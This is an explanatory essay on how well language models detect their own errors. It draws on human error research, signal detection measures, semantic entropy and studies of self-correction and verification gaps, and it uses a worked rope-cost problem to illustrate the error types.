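# Can a language model detect its own errors, and which kinds escape it?

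## Kinds of error, and what it means to detect one

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece based on everything before it. Training on a very large body of writing enables it to answer questions, solve problems and write software, but some of what it writes is wrong. A model can also take one of its own answers as input and judge it. Developers often use this ability to have models review their own code, recheck their own arithmetic and criticize their own plans before a person looks at the result. How useful such a review is depends on which errors a model can detect without outside help.

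People catch some kinds of their own errors more often than others, and psychologists studied this long before language models existed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people perform with machines and procedures, sorted errors into types and later asked which types people are likely to notice when they make them. Much of their vocabulary also applies to models, but the terms about intention apply poorly.

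### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason based his best-known classification of errors on intention. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he calls an error a slip or a lapse when an intended action does not go as planned. He calls it a mistake when the action goes as planned but fails to bring about what the person wanted, because the plan was at fault.

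A slip is a failure in carrying out a good plan. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines it as doing something one does not intend. Reason's medical example is a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. A lapse is a failure of memory in which a step of a good plan is left out or done too late, as when a nurse gives a dose of medication behind schedule.

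Mistakes are either rule-based or knowledge-based, a distinction that goes back to the three levels of performance described by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, a practised routine runs largely automatically. At the rule-based level, a person recognizes a familiar kind of situation and applies a stored rule. At the knowledge-based level, the person has no rule to apply and must work the problem out from general knowledge. In *Performance levels and error types*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Human Error*, Reason assigned slips and lapses to the skill-based level and mistakes to the other two. A physician who adjusts an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease but uses the wrong formula makes a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease requires an adjustment, and so makes none, makes a knowledge-based mistake.

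A rule-based mistake can come from applying a good rule in the wrong situation. In Reason's example, a family doctor has been right all week during a flu epidemic to treat fever as a sign of flu, but then mistakes a feverish child with meningitis for another flu case.

Violations differ from all of these. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines a violation as a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, and adds that most are well-meant, such as taking a shortcut to get the job done. A person who breaks a rule on purpose already knows it, so self-checking has nothing to detect, and whether they report the violation depends on their candour. Outsiders can't always tell a violation from a mistake, and HSE warns that investigators often treat mistakes caused by poor training as violations.

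### Something to compare the action with

To notice an error, a person needs something to compare the action with. For a slip, this is their own intention. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, a review of earlier research, give the example of someone who means to make coffee but absent-mindedly makes tea. The tea contradicts the intention, so they will notice the error as soon as their attention returns to what they are doing. But someone who wrongly thinks water must be boiled before it is poured into the coffee machine does exactly what they intended, so comparing the action with the intention will not reveal the error.

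Abigail Sellen's 1994 diary study, *Detection of Everyday Errors*, used nearly 600 everyday slips and mistakes to classify how people notice their errors. As Blavier and colleagues summarize her scheme, people notice some errors in the action itself, as when a typist knows that a finger went wrong without looking at the screen. They notice others from the outcome, others when something blocks the next step (the wrong key will not open the door), and the rest only when another person points them out. People can detect slips in any of these ways. A mistake gives no sign in the action, so the person can detect it only from the outcome, an obstacle or another person. The outcome helps only if the person had some expectation about it, can perceive it, and connects the surprise with what they did.

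Blavier and colleagues cite experiments in which observers detected an operator's mistakes more easily than the operator's slips, the reverse of the usual order. This supports the view that detection is comparison, because an observer has an independent idea of the right plan but cannot see what the operator meant to do.

Lapses fit less neatly. A forgotten step conflicts with the intention, but the person has forgotten that intention, and a missing step leaves nothing to observe. Blavier and colleagues report that omissions are harder to detect than any other error, even though they are classed with slips by origin. Reason also expects omissions to be the most frequent type, since a person can drop a step when forming, storing, carrying out or checking a plan.

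### The same types in a language model

Suppose a harbour master wants to rope off a rectangle 12 fathoms long and 7 fathoms wide, leaving a 2-fathom gap for boats. If rope costs 5 dollars a foot, how much will the harbour master spend? The perimeter is 38 fathoms, and subtracting the gap leaves 36. A fathom is six feet, so the harbour master needs 216 feet of rope, which costs 1,080 dollars. A model can get this problem wrong in at least four ways.

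| Type of error | What goes wrong | Answer | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Works out 216 feet, then copies it as 261 | $1,305 | The model's own previous line |
| Lapse | Drops the gap for boats and buys rope for 38 fathoms | $1,140 | The wording of the problem |
| Rule-based mistake | Multiplies 12 by 7, the method for an area, and carries on from there | $2,460 | The question, once somebody sets the method beside it |
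| Knowledge-based mistake | Takes a fathom to be five feet | $900 | Nothing in the problem or the answer, only a reference work |

The last column applies the comparison idea to each error. A model that re-reads its work has both the miscopied number and the original in front of it. The dropped condition is harder to detect because the model has to go back to the problem and look for something its answer does not mention. The condition is still there in the text, though, whereas a forgetful nurse may have no written reminder. Rechecking the arithmetic won't expose the false fathom, because the answer is consistent with the model's mistaken premise that a fathom is five feet. If the user had said to take the length of a fathom from an attached table and the model skipped the table to save time, that would be a violation, even though the answer might be right.

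The evidence that models make the same kinds of error as people is strongest for rule-based mistakes. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they had a language model propose small edits to a program for the correct rule, ran the edited programs, and kept those that reproduced the answer exactly. They found such programs for about half of the errors they considered, for humans and models alike. Many of the recovered rules were simpler than the correct one. For about a fifth of the human errors they could model, the rule fitted some of the examples but not others. One such rule picked the rightmost object instead of the least common one, which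 worked for the first two examples but failed on the third. They found that reasoning models also tended to oversimplify and settle for a partial fit. A recovered rule would produce the wrong answer, but LeGris and colleagues say it does not describe how the solver arrived at it.

It is doubtful that Reason's scheme transfers to models, because it depends on what the person intended, and nobody observes what a model intends, if it intends anything. The same output often has several possible explanations. In the harbour problem, 12 times 7 may come from a misreading of the question, a wrong belief about what the formula gives, or a familiar routine that took over. Reason calls that last case in people a strong habit intrusion and counts it as a slip. One of his examples is a Welsh bus driver who in 1982 took a double-decker under a low bridge on a route he normally drove with a single-decker.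 Published schemes for models have the same ambiguity. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) sorts a reasoning model's errors into five categories. It classes computing an area when the question asks for a perimeter as a problem comprehension error, and using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference as a conceptual error, but the two can look much alike in the model's output.

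Researchers who study human error have had the same difficulty. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), which reviews error classifications for people who study spreadsheet errors, calls Rasmussen's levels questionable as a tool for finished work, because one normally has to hear a person think aloud to know whether they are applying a rule or reasoning from general knowledge. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have used that text as a substitute for thinking aloud. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) compared 144 recordings of people talking their way through unfamiliar video games with the logs of language-model agents playing the same games. They marked false beliefs about how a game works, plans that failed, and inputs that differed from the intended one. People corrected 134 of 136 wrong inputs and 11 of 15 false beliefs.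 In their successful runs, the agents corrected 6 of 7 wrong inputs and 451 of 593 false beliefs. The study shows that annotators can apply one scheme to both groups, but the correction rates need more caution, because the games respond to every move, the human recordings are also all of successful runs, and seven wrong inputs is a very small sample. The stated reasoning may also mislead, since it does not always match the process that produced the answer, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

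Ezell and colleagues sensibly apply human-factors categories to AI agents, sorting failures into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. They state that these categories are for analysis and assume nothing about a human-like mind. For example, a coding agent that overlooks existing code and plans to build a duplicate has made an observation error, regardless of its internal processes.

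For self-detection, two tests can stand in for intention. The first is whether the model would reject the doubtful step if shown it with the problem in a fresh conversation, without the surrounding reasoning or any hint of who wrote it. The second is whether the error recurs when the model attempts the problem again. If a model rejects "216 feet at 5 dollars a foot comes to 1,305 dollars" and gets 1,080 on its next try, the error behaves like a slip, because the model had what it needed to do better. If a model approves "a fathom is five feet" and writes it again next time, the error behaves like a knowledge-based mistake. The area method could fall in between, since a model might repeat it on every attempt and yet reject it when shown it beside the question.

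These tests have weak points. A tester can't show the model an omission by itself, so the model has to see the whole answer along with the original problem. A second attempt is informative only if the model chooses its words with some randomness, because a model set to always pick the likeliest word will tend to repeat itself whatever caused the error. Some models also approve nearly everything, so their approval of a false statement reveals very little about what they know.

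### Noticing, finding and putting right

Detection, localization and correction are separate abilities, and results for one are weak evidence about the others. Detection is noticing that something is wrong, without necessarily knowing what. Localization is finding where the error is, and correction is fixing it. Blavier and colleagues describe a similar sequence for people, with identification of the error as the middle step. They stress that a person can detect an error without identifying it, or identify it without being able to recover from it.

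The difference between the first two is easy to miss in experiments, because a checker that rejects answers indiscriminately will reject many wrong ones without having found an error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models accept or reject recommendations, guards against this by recording whether a model that rejects a faulty recommendation also names the criterion that the recommendation violates. The rejection counts as a hit for the right reason only if the model names that criterion.

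At least on trivia questions, a model that detects an error often fails to correct it. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, answer about 7,200 trivia questions. They then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked for a second answer. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers that it had flagged as wrong. But only 28% to 40% of the answers it changed became correct, and this share was about the same whether or not the model had flagged the answer first. Overall accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%.

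This was intrinsic self-correction, meaning that the model revised its answer without help from a tool, an answer key, a person or another model. Revision with an outside check, such as running the code, looking up the fathom or asking the harbour master, uses information the model did not supply. The video games in Liu and colleagues' study also provide an outside check, since each move produces a result. An experimenter can provide one unintentionally by asking for a second try only after wrong answers, because the request then reveals that the answer was wrong.

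### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

A model that catches 90% of its errors may still be a poor checker if it also rejects many right answers. A checker that rejects everything catches 100% of errors. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same point with a memory test in which people are shown 25 faces they have seen before. Someone who says "yes" to all 25 may have a perfect memory or no memory at all, and the test can distinguish the two only if it also includes new faces.

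Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two things that a single rate confuses. One is sensitivity, how well the checker tells right from wrong. The other is bias, its general leaning towards one verdict. Let H be the share of right answers that the checker approves and F the share of wrong answers that it approves, so that the detection rate is 1 − F and the false-alarm rate, in the everyday sense of crying wolf, is 1 − H. In the form that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give:

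d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d' of 0 means the checker cannot tell correct output from errors, and a higher d' means it can distinguish them better. A c of 0 means the checker has no bias, while a negative c means it is biased towards approval and a positive c means it is biased towards rejection.

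Suppose a model approves 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its d' is then about 1.28, which means it has some ability to tell the two apart, and its c is about −0.64, which means it is markedly biased towards approval. A checker with the same d' and no bias would approve about 74% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones. Because its threshold is different, it would catch 74% of the errors instead of 50%, but it would also reject 26% of the right answers instead of 10%. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, the model flags 140 answers, of which 50 are errors, and the unbiased checker flags 308, of which 74 are errors. Which is better depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

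Checkers in published studies can be biased towards approval or towards rejection. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. They report a d' of 1.67 and a c of −1.34, a strong bias towards approval. (They call this criterion conservative; in Stanislaw and Todorov's usage a negative c is liberal.) *Beyond Accuracy* describes an overseer with the opposite bias, which rejects 99% of faulty recommendations and 58% of sound ones. That paper counts rejection as the positive response, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are the reverse of H and F here. Converted, H is 42% and F is 1%, which gives a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about +1.3. The overseer detects 99% of errors and Gemma 32%, mostly because the overseer rejects more readily.

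When a checker gives a score instead of a yes or no, such as a confidence from 0 to 100, researchers often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots H against F for every possible threshold on the score. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The confidence Gemma stated in its answers had an AUROC of 0.74. Under the standard assumptions that scores for right and wrong answers are each normally distributed with the same spread, a d' of 1.28 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82.

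Those assumptions may fail for a language model, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes its use of the theory as "functional, not literal". It uses the theory to break down performance and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. The paper also notes that a model writes the answers it judges, whereas a listener in a hearing test does not make the tones. The score therefore depends on the errors as well as the checker. When Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma judge wrong answers that they had planted, its d' was 2.57 for plausible answers and 5.08 for answers unrelated to the question, compared with 1.67 for answers it had written itself.

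## How well people catch their own errors

To measure how often people detect their own errors, researchers need a list of every error, including those people never noticed. They can easily compile one for a statistics problem with a known solution, but doing so for an ordinary day is almost impossible. Human-factors researchers have studied error detection using laboratory problems, diaries, simulators and incident reports. In the laboratory and in simulators, people usually detected most of their slips without help. The evidence on mistakes is less consistent, and people seem to miss many of their omissions.

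### Solving problems aloud

In the laboratory, researchers often study error detection by having people think aloud while they solve a problem. The researcher knows the right solution and can count all the errors, and can tell from what people say when they notice one. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had ten people work through two statistics problems this way. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors (45%). About half of the detected errors were computational, but this would show that computational errors are easier to detect only if they made up less than half of all the errors.

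People most often noticed an error when they saw an extreme value, which would look wrong whatever method produced it. Allwood and Montgomery also instructed ten people to check the previous step after completing each one. These instructions eliminated nine errors, and no one found an error by repeating a solution without being prompted by them. But people strongly tended to respond to the instructions routinely or with little thought.

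Allwood ran a larger study in 1984, with sixteen people and again two statistics problems. Alexander's 1998 master's thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, summarizes the results by type of error. Participants detected 69% of their errors overall. They detected 87% of execution errors, which Alexander equates with slips, but only 52% of errors in the choice of solution method, which correspond roughly to rule-based mistakes.

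Execution errors made up 62% of the total and method errors 21%. For the overall detection rate to be 69%, people must have detected only about a quarter of the remaining errors, more than half of which were skipped steps. This fits Alexander's remark that Allwood's study suggests people have difficulty detecting their own omissions.

People also noticed the two main types of error in different ways. They found 64% of their execution errors by suddenly seeing what was wrong, and another 22% after a result struck them as odd. For method errors, the figures were 23% and 26%. People found just 2% of execution errors and 5% of method errors through checks they made without any prior suspicion.

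In a 1987 study by Rizzo and colleagues, which Alexander also summarizes, sixteen people thought aloud while they searched a computer database. They made 1,277 errors and detected 1,097, or 86%. In one condition, the complexity of the task varied between sessions, and people detected each type of error at about the same rate (84% of slips and lapses, 86% of rule-based mistakes and 82% of knowledge-based mistakes). In the other, they looked for a different item in the same record each time, and detected about 95% of slips and lapses and 94% of rule-based mistakes, but only 68% of knowledge-based ones.

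How people noticed an error varied more consistently with its type. In both conditions, they found most slips and lapses suddenly, and found knowledge-based mistakes mainly because a result looked strange. A database returns something after every query, so a person with a wrong idea of how it works keeps getting evidence against that idea. A statistics problem on paper gives no such feedback, which may be one reason people in Rizzo's study detected many more of their mistakes than people in Allwood's.

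### What people write in diaries

Laboratory tasks are short and narrow, so Abigail Sellen collected errors from everyday life for *Detection of Everyday Errors*. Alexander gives percentages from Sellen's earlier account of this research, from 1990, in which 75 people reported their errors and how they detected them. Lapses made up 26.2% of the errors. People detected most of the slips and mistakes from the outcome (39.5% of all errors). They detected the others when another person stepped in (15.6%), from the action itself (11.2%), or when an obstacle stopped them (7.6%).

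These shares add up to 100%, so they can be recalculated without the lapses. On that basis, people noticed about 79% of their recorded slips and mistakes without another person's help, and noticed more than half from the outcome. Sellen set lapses aside because people detect them by a different process. Something reminds them of the forgotten intention, it comes back to them unprompted, or they are left with an unmet goal.

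A diary contains only errors that the writer or someone else noticed, so the 79% is not a detection rate. A person who acts on a false belief for years without finding out has nothing to write down. This also distorts comparisons between types of error. Types that people rarely detect will hardly appear in their diaries, and the few cases that do appear will all have been detected.

A hospital study that Barker published in 1962 suggests how much a diary could leave out. As Alexander describes it, an observer watched nine nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors. The nurses, including one who made eight of the errors, noticed none of them. Missed doses accounted for 37% of the errors, and drugs that nobody had ordered for that patient for another 18%. The errors went unnoticed partly because nurses updated patient records from medication cards without comparing them again with the physician's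 original orders, so nothing in front of them contradicted the error.

Barker's team extrapolated from its observation period to an estimate of about 51,000 errors a year, but staff filed only 36 incident reports. The estimate is crude because it rests on nine nurses, but even if it is far too high, the reports would cover a tiny fraction of the errors.

### Simulators and cockpits

In a simulator, researchers can watch for every error while people do something close to their real job. In Woods's 1984 simulator study, as Blavier and colleagues report it, operators easily detected their execution errors. But it took an outsider with what the review calls a "new mind" to detect errors of diagnosis, in which the operators misunderstood what was happening to the system. The review attributes this to fixation, in which operators hold on to their first picture of the situation instead of revising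 it.

Van Eekhout and Rouse observed something similar in 1981 in a simulated supertanker engine control room. Thirty-six marine engineering officers dealt with a series of faults and made 86 errors. According to Alexander's summary, 27% of the errors involved carrying out a procedure incompletely, which included skipping steps or doing them in the wrong order. In another 26%, officers misidentified the fault, and in 13% they formed a theory about it before fully observing the system. Officers sometimes missed an error because what they saw partly matched what they expected. They relied on the evidence that fitted and carried on without looking for evidence that might not.

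But a newcomer does not always help. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Doireau and others in which another person detected only 30% of errors. Outsiders did better when they were experts in the field and when they were present as the error happened. Some of the newcomer's advantage in Woods's study could therefore have come from knowledge rather than distance from the problem.

Alexander's own study used reports from working pilots to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator and NASA set up in 1975 to collect voluntary, confidential accounts of incidents. Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports about commercial passenger flights and kept the 245 that described a specific crew error and how it was discovered. Two researchers classified each report independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

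When the reports made clear who detected the error, the pilot who made it had done so in 24% of cases. Air traffic controllers detected 53%, the other crew member 19%, and ground staff 4%. Pilots detected 14% of their own slips, 26% of their lapses and 19% of their mistakes. Slips had the lowest rate, which would reverse the laboratory finding, but the differences between the three types were not statistically significant.

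But these percentages are weak evidence of how often pilots catch slips, because the slips in the database are mostly ones that pilots had missed for some time. One captain in the study meant to set an altitude of 8,000 feet and entered 3,000. If the captain had corrected the number at once, there would have been no incident to report. Pilots also have a strong reason to report once a controller has seen them break a rule, because reporting gives them some protection from penalties.

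Slips made up only 20% of the errors in the reports, compared with 41% for lapses and 39% for mistakes. Alexander takes this as a sign that pilots correct most slips before they cause trouble. This is plausible and agrees with the laboratory studies, but we can't confirm it from the reports without knowing how many slips pilots make in total.

The reports are more useful for understanding why people miss some of their own errors. A pilot who mishears a clearance and flies what they think they heard is doing what they intended, so the controller, or the other pilot who heard the same radio call, usually has to notice the error.

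They also show that routine checks can catch lapses. A routine check was the cue in 17 of the 36 lapses that the crew detected themselves, more than any other cue. In Allwood's study, such checks found only 2% to 5% of errors. The difference is probably because a pilot's regular cross-check covers each of the aircraft's settings whether or not anything seems wrong, and a forgotten step gives the pilot no other reason to look. But the check often came after the lapse had already led to a violation.

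Alexander was surprised to find that pilots detected 12 of their 24 knowledge-based mistakes but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones, a statistically significant difference. Alexander suggests that people applying a familiar rule feel sure of it and don't look for contrary evidence, while people working out an unfamiliar problem are less certain and watch the results more closely. This explanation is reasonable, but the samples are small, and the results from Rizzo's second condition point the other way.

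### The figures that people quote

Writers on safety often summarize this with a few percentages. SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an article in an online aviation safety reference, says that people detect on average 86% of their skill-based errors, 73% of their rule-based errors and 70% of their knowledge-based errors. It puts the share that people both detect and correct at about 70%, 50% and 25%, respectively.

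Alexander traces the first of these numbers to James Reason, who in 1990 averaged the results of three studies, by Allwood, by Rizzo and colleagues, and by Bagnara and colleagues, and got 86.1%. The other two detection figures probably also come from Reason's chapter *The detection of errors* in his book *Human Error*. SKYbrary's range for rule-based errors, 50% to 90%, is close to the range of results from Allwood (52%) and Rizzo's two conditions (86% and 94%).

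| Source of the figures | Skill-based errors | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | 87% (execution errors only) | 52% | Not given |
| Rizzo, database, varied complexity | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| Rizzo, database, same record | 95% | 94% | 68% |
| Alexander, pilots' incident reports | 19% | 10% | 50% |
| SKYbrary, averages | 86% | 73% | 70% |

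The averages combine small groups of people doing quite different tasks, and the detection rate for rule-based mistakes varies more between laboratory tasks than the averages vary between error types. The studies therefore do not support treating 73% as a stable estimate of the share of rule-based mistakes that people detect. Alexander points out that the 86% covers slips and lapses together. It does not show that people detect both equally well, and Allwood's evidence on skipped steps suggests that they do not.

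The correction figures have no traceable source. SKYbrary cites no study for them, and Alexander's review of the research behind the detection figures contains no correction rates by type. If they were right, people would go on to correct about 81% of the skill-based errors they detect, 68% of the rule-based ones and 36% of the knowledge-based ones, so the types would differ far more in correction than in detection. This is somewhat plausible, because someone who lacked a fact when they made an error may still lack it after they notice that something is wrong. Blavier and colleagues cite research by Doireau in which people recovered from around 90% of the errors they detected themselves, but don't break this figure down by type.

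Skill-based errors are so common that they would be the largest group of missed errors, even though people detect them best. SKYbrary puts 61% of all errors at the skill-based level, 27% at the rule-based level and 11% at the knowledge-based level. Together with its detection rates, these shares imply that people miss about 19 of every 100 errors, and that about 9 of those 19 are skill-based.

People can also disagree about what counts as an error. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation quotes, Reason observes that mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time and can remain "a matter of debate" even after someone detects them, because it isn't always obvious what the ideal plan would have been. Unlike statistics problems, many decisions at work have no correct solution, so a detection rate for mistakes at work would depend partly on whose judgment the researcher accepted.

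### The same argument under another name

People may also miss a mistake because they judge their own reasoning leniently. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by having people judge their own arguments without knowing whose they were.

In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five short logic problems, choosing among five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument presented as another participant's, and could change their minds. On one problem, the reminder showed an answer they had not given, and the answer and argument presented as another participant's were their own.

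When the experimenters described the trick afterwards, 53% said they had noticed it. The rest rejected 56% of their own arguments, including 66% of those for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones. The share of people with the right answer on that problem rose from 41% to 62%.

A second experiment, with 174 people, also measured how critical they were of their own answers under normal conditions. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then had to justify it and could change it. People who later missed the trick changed their first answer to the problem in question 24% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so having to justify an answer didn't help them tell good answers from bad. When the same people later took their own arguments for someone else's, they rejected 69% of those for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

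In signal detection terms, people became better at telling right from wrong, with d' rising from about −0.1, which is no better than chance, to about 0.7. They also became less lenient, with the bias measure c moving from about −0.8, a clear leaning towards approval, to about +0.2.

The headline figure of 56% is less striking than it sounds. People chose between the answer they believed was theirs and the one they believed was someone else's, so a person choosing at random would have rejected their own argument half the time. The difference in how often people rejected right and wrong answers is better evidence. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, an article about the study, suggests that some participants may not have been paying attention, but inattentive people should have rejected good and bad arguments about equally often. Those who noticed the trick did tend to be better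 at the problems, so the results come from a weaker group.

The design has a weakness unrelated to inattention. The false reminder gave the right answer to everyone who had originally been wrong. They therefore judged their own faulty argument while believing they had chosen the right answer, and an error is easier to see beside the correct answer. Trouche and colleagues did rule out the simpler possibility that people improve just by seeing a problem twice, because participants in the second experiment had already seen it twice before the trick and had not improved. To measure how much of the effect comes from authorship alone, an experimenter would have to keep the competing answer the same and change only who appeared to have made the argument.

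## Why some errors are visible from the inside and others are not

To detect its own error, a person or a model has to judge the answer differently the second time, using much the same knowledge. How often this can work depends on how independent the second judgment is of the first. A check that repeats the process behind the answer will tend to repeat its errors.

### A signal that can disagree with the answer

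In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) built a mathematical model of how people judge their own decisions. An observer has to say whether a display is moving left or right. They get a noisy reading, X, which tends to be positive when the display moves right and negative when it moves left. The observer answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise.

In the simplest version, which Fleming and Daw call first-order, the observer also uses X to judge whether the answer was correct. Suppose the two directions are equally common, and the readings follow a normal curve around +1 or −1 with standard deviation σ. The probability that the display is moving right is then:

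P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²))

This is above 0.5 whenever X is above zero, which is exactly when the observer answers "right". The same is true in reverse for "left", so confidence in the chosen answer never falls below 0.5. If σ is 1 and the display is moving left, an unlucky reading of 0.05 will make the observer answer "right" with about 52% confidence. They may feel unsure, but they can't conclude that "left" was the better answer.

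They can detect the error if more evidence arrives after the choice. If a second, equally reliable reading is −1, the probability of "right" given both readings is only 13%.

In the more general second-order version, one reading determines the choice and another informs the judgment. Both readings are noisy, and their noise may be correlated. The observer uses the second reading and the answer they gave to estimate how likely that answer is to be right, as they would for someone else's answer. If σ is 1 for both readings, the observer answers correctly 84% of the time. By Fleming and Daw's equations, an observer who judges ideally will detect 57% of their errors and wrongly reject 3% of their right answers if the noise in the two readings is independent. If the correlation is 0.5, they will detect only 34% of their errors, with about the same rate of false alarms. As the correlation approaches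 1, the share they detect falls to zero. The second reading is equally accurate in all these cases, so the difference comes only from the correlation.

The theory also predicts that people should judge their accuracy better after answering than before, because an answer contains some information about the reading behind it. Fleming and Daw cite an anagram experiment in which this happened. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports the same improvement in two further experiments, but the predicted drop in overall confidence in only one. As Yeung and Summerfield (2012) point out in *Metacognition in human decision-making*, research on confidence and error monitoring has mostly used simple, discrete decisions. Its findings may not apply to writing a proof or a program, which involves many decisions that depend on each other.

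Kumaran and colleagues tested the second-order account with measurements inside a model. They treat the probabilities of the words in an answer as the first-order signal, and propose that the second signal arises once the answer is complete, when the model can assess how well the whole answer fits the question. They compare this to a person who can't recall a name but recognizes that a suggested name is wrong.

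The comparison with the observer is imperfect because a model that picks the most likely word at each step does not always produce the most likely complete answer, so even the first-order signal could favour a different answer. The floor of 0.5 also applies only when there are two possible answers. An open question has many, and the most likely one might have a probability of only 20%. The first-order signal can then show that the answer is probably wrong, but not which answer would be better.

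### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

The simplest check is to ask the model the same question again. This exposes variable errors, which appear in only some attempts, but not stable errors, which recur.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt is wrong with probability 0.2, independently of the others. A majority of five attempts is wrong only if at least three are, which happens about 6% of the time, so voting makes the model more reliable. If each attempt is instead wrong with probability 0.9, the majority is wrong about 99% of the time, and voting makes the model less reliable.

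When a model answers the same question several times, agreement between its answers isn't enough to show that they are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten is about as consistent as one that gives the right answer nine times in ten. Agreement is good evidence that the answer is right only if there is some other reason to think that such repeated errors are rare.

The independence in this calculation applies to attempts at a single question. It usually fails across a set of questions, because some are much harder for the model than others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on each of 80 questions and a 90% chance on each of another 20, for an average error rate of 26%. The majority of five attempts is wrong on about 21% of the questions, and further attempts only bring this down to 20%. If every question had the same 26% error rate, the majority of five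 would be wrong about 11% of the time, and enough attempts would eliminate almost all errors. Two attempts at the same question are both wrong 17% of the time, compared with the 7% expected if errors fell on questions at random.

Open questions are more favourable to this approach, because wrong answers can differ from each other as well as from the right one. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that makes use of this. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a language model group the answers that meant the same thing, with two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then computed:

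SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of meaning c. A simple estimate is the share of sampled answers with that meaning. If all ten answers agree, the semantic entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten mean different things, it is 2.3. Grouping by meaning matters because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are worded differently but give the same answer.

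Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79. Prompting the model to judge whether its main answer was true, after showing it several of its own answers and some worked examples, scored 0.70. Variation in the models' answers predicted errors better than their own verdicts did. However, the models were fairly weak by current standards, and Farquhar and colleagues noticed that the verdicts seemed to improve with model size.

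"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" presents a method for detecting confabulations, which are errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. In the paper's example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a different one. The paper states that the method does not help with systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from training data or consistent failures of reasoning. A model that has wrongly learned that a fathom is five feet will give that answer ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy will be 0.

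The measure still predicted errors well, so Farquhar and colleagues conclude that confabulations are one of the main kinds of error. This is reasonable for their tests, but they left out the reference passages that came with some of the questions, partly to induce confabulations. Stable errors may make up a larger share when a model has the relevant documents. The measure can also raise false alarms. When one model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the grouping step counted these as different meanings, although both were right.

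### When checking is easier than producing

Asking a model the same question again repeats the process that produced its answer, but checking the answer can use a different, easier process. Most people would have to try many candidates to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but they could check that 89 and 97 work with a single multiplication. Researchers say a model has a generation-verification gap when it is better at checking answers than at producing them.

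Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap by what checking achieves. The model writes many answers to each question, scores them all, and keeps those with good scores. The gap is the accuracy of the answers it keeps minus the accuracy of all its answers. For a single question, suppose a share a of the answers are right, and the model approves a share H of the right answers and F of the wrong ones. The kept answers are then right with probability aH / [aH + (1 − a)F], and subtracting a gives:

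gap = a(1 − a)(H − F) / [aH + (1 − a)F]

If half of a model's answers are right, and it approves 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, then about 64% of the approved answers are right. Keeping only those answers therefore raises accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The gain is zero if the model approves right and wrong answers equally often. It is also zero if the model never answers the question correctly, because there is no right answer to keep. A model might therefore detect an error it makes every time and still gain nothing by filtering its answers.

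Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from several families of models and measured how much accuracy rose when each model filtered its own answers. On maths problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing. With some checking methods, the gain, as a share of the possible improvement, grew with the computation used in training.

One study tested the hypothesis that a model that has not learned a fact is no better at recognizing it than at recalling it. Qwen-2 models answered 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. They got between about 14% and 41% right, and filtering the answers by the models' own judgments changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

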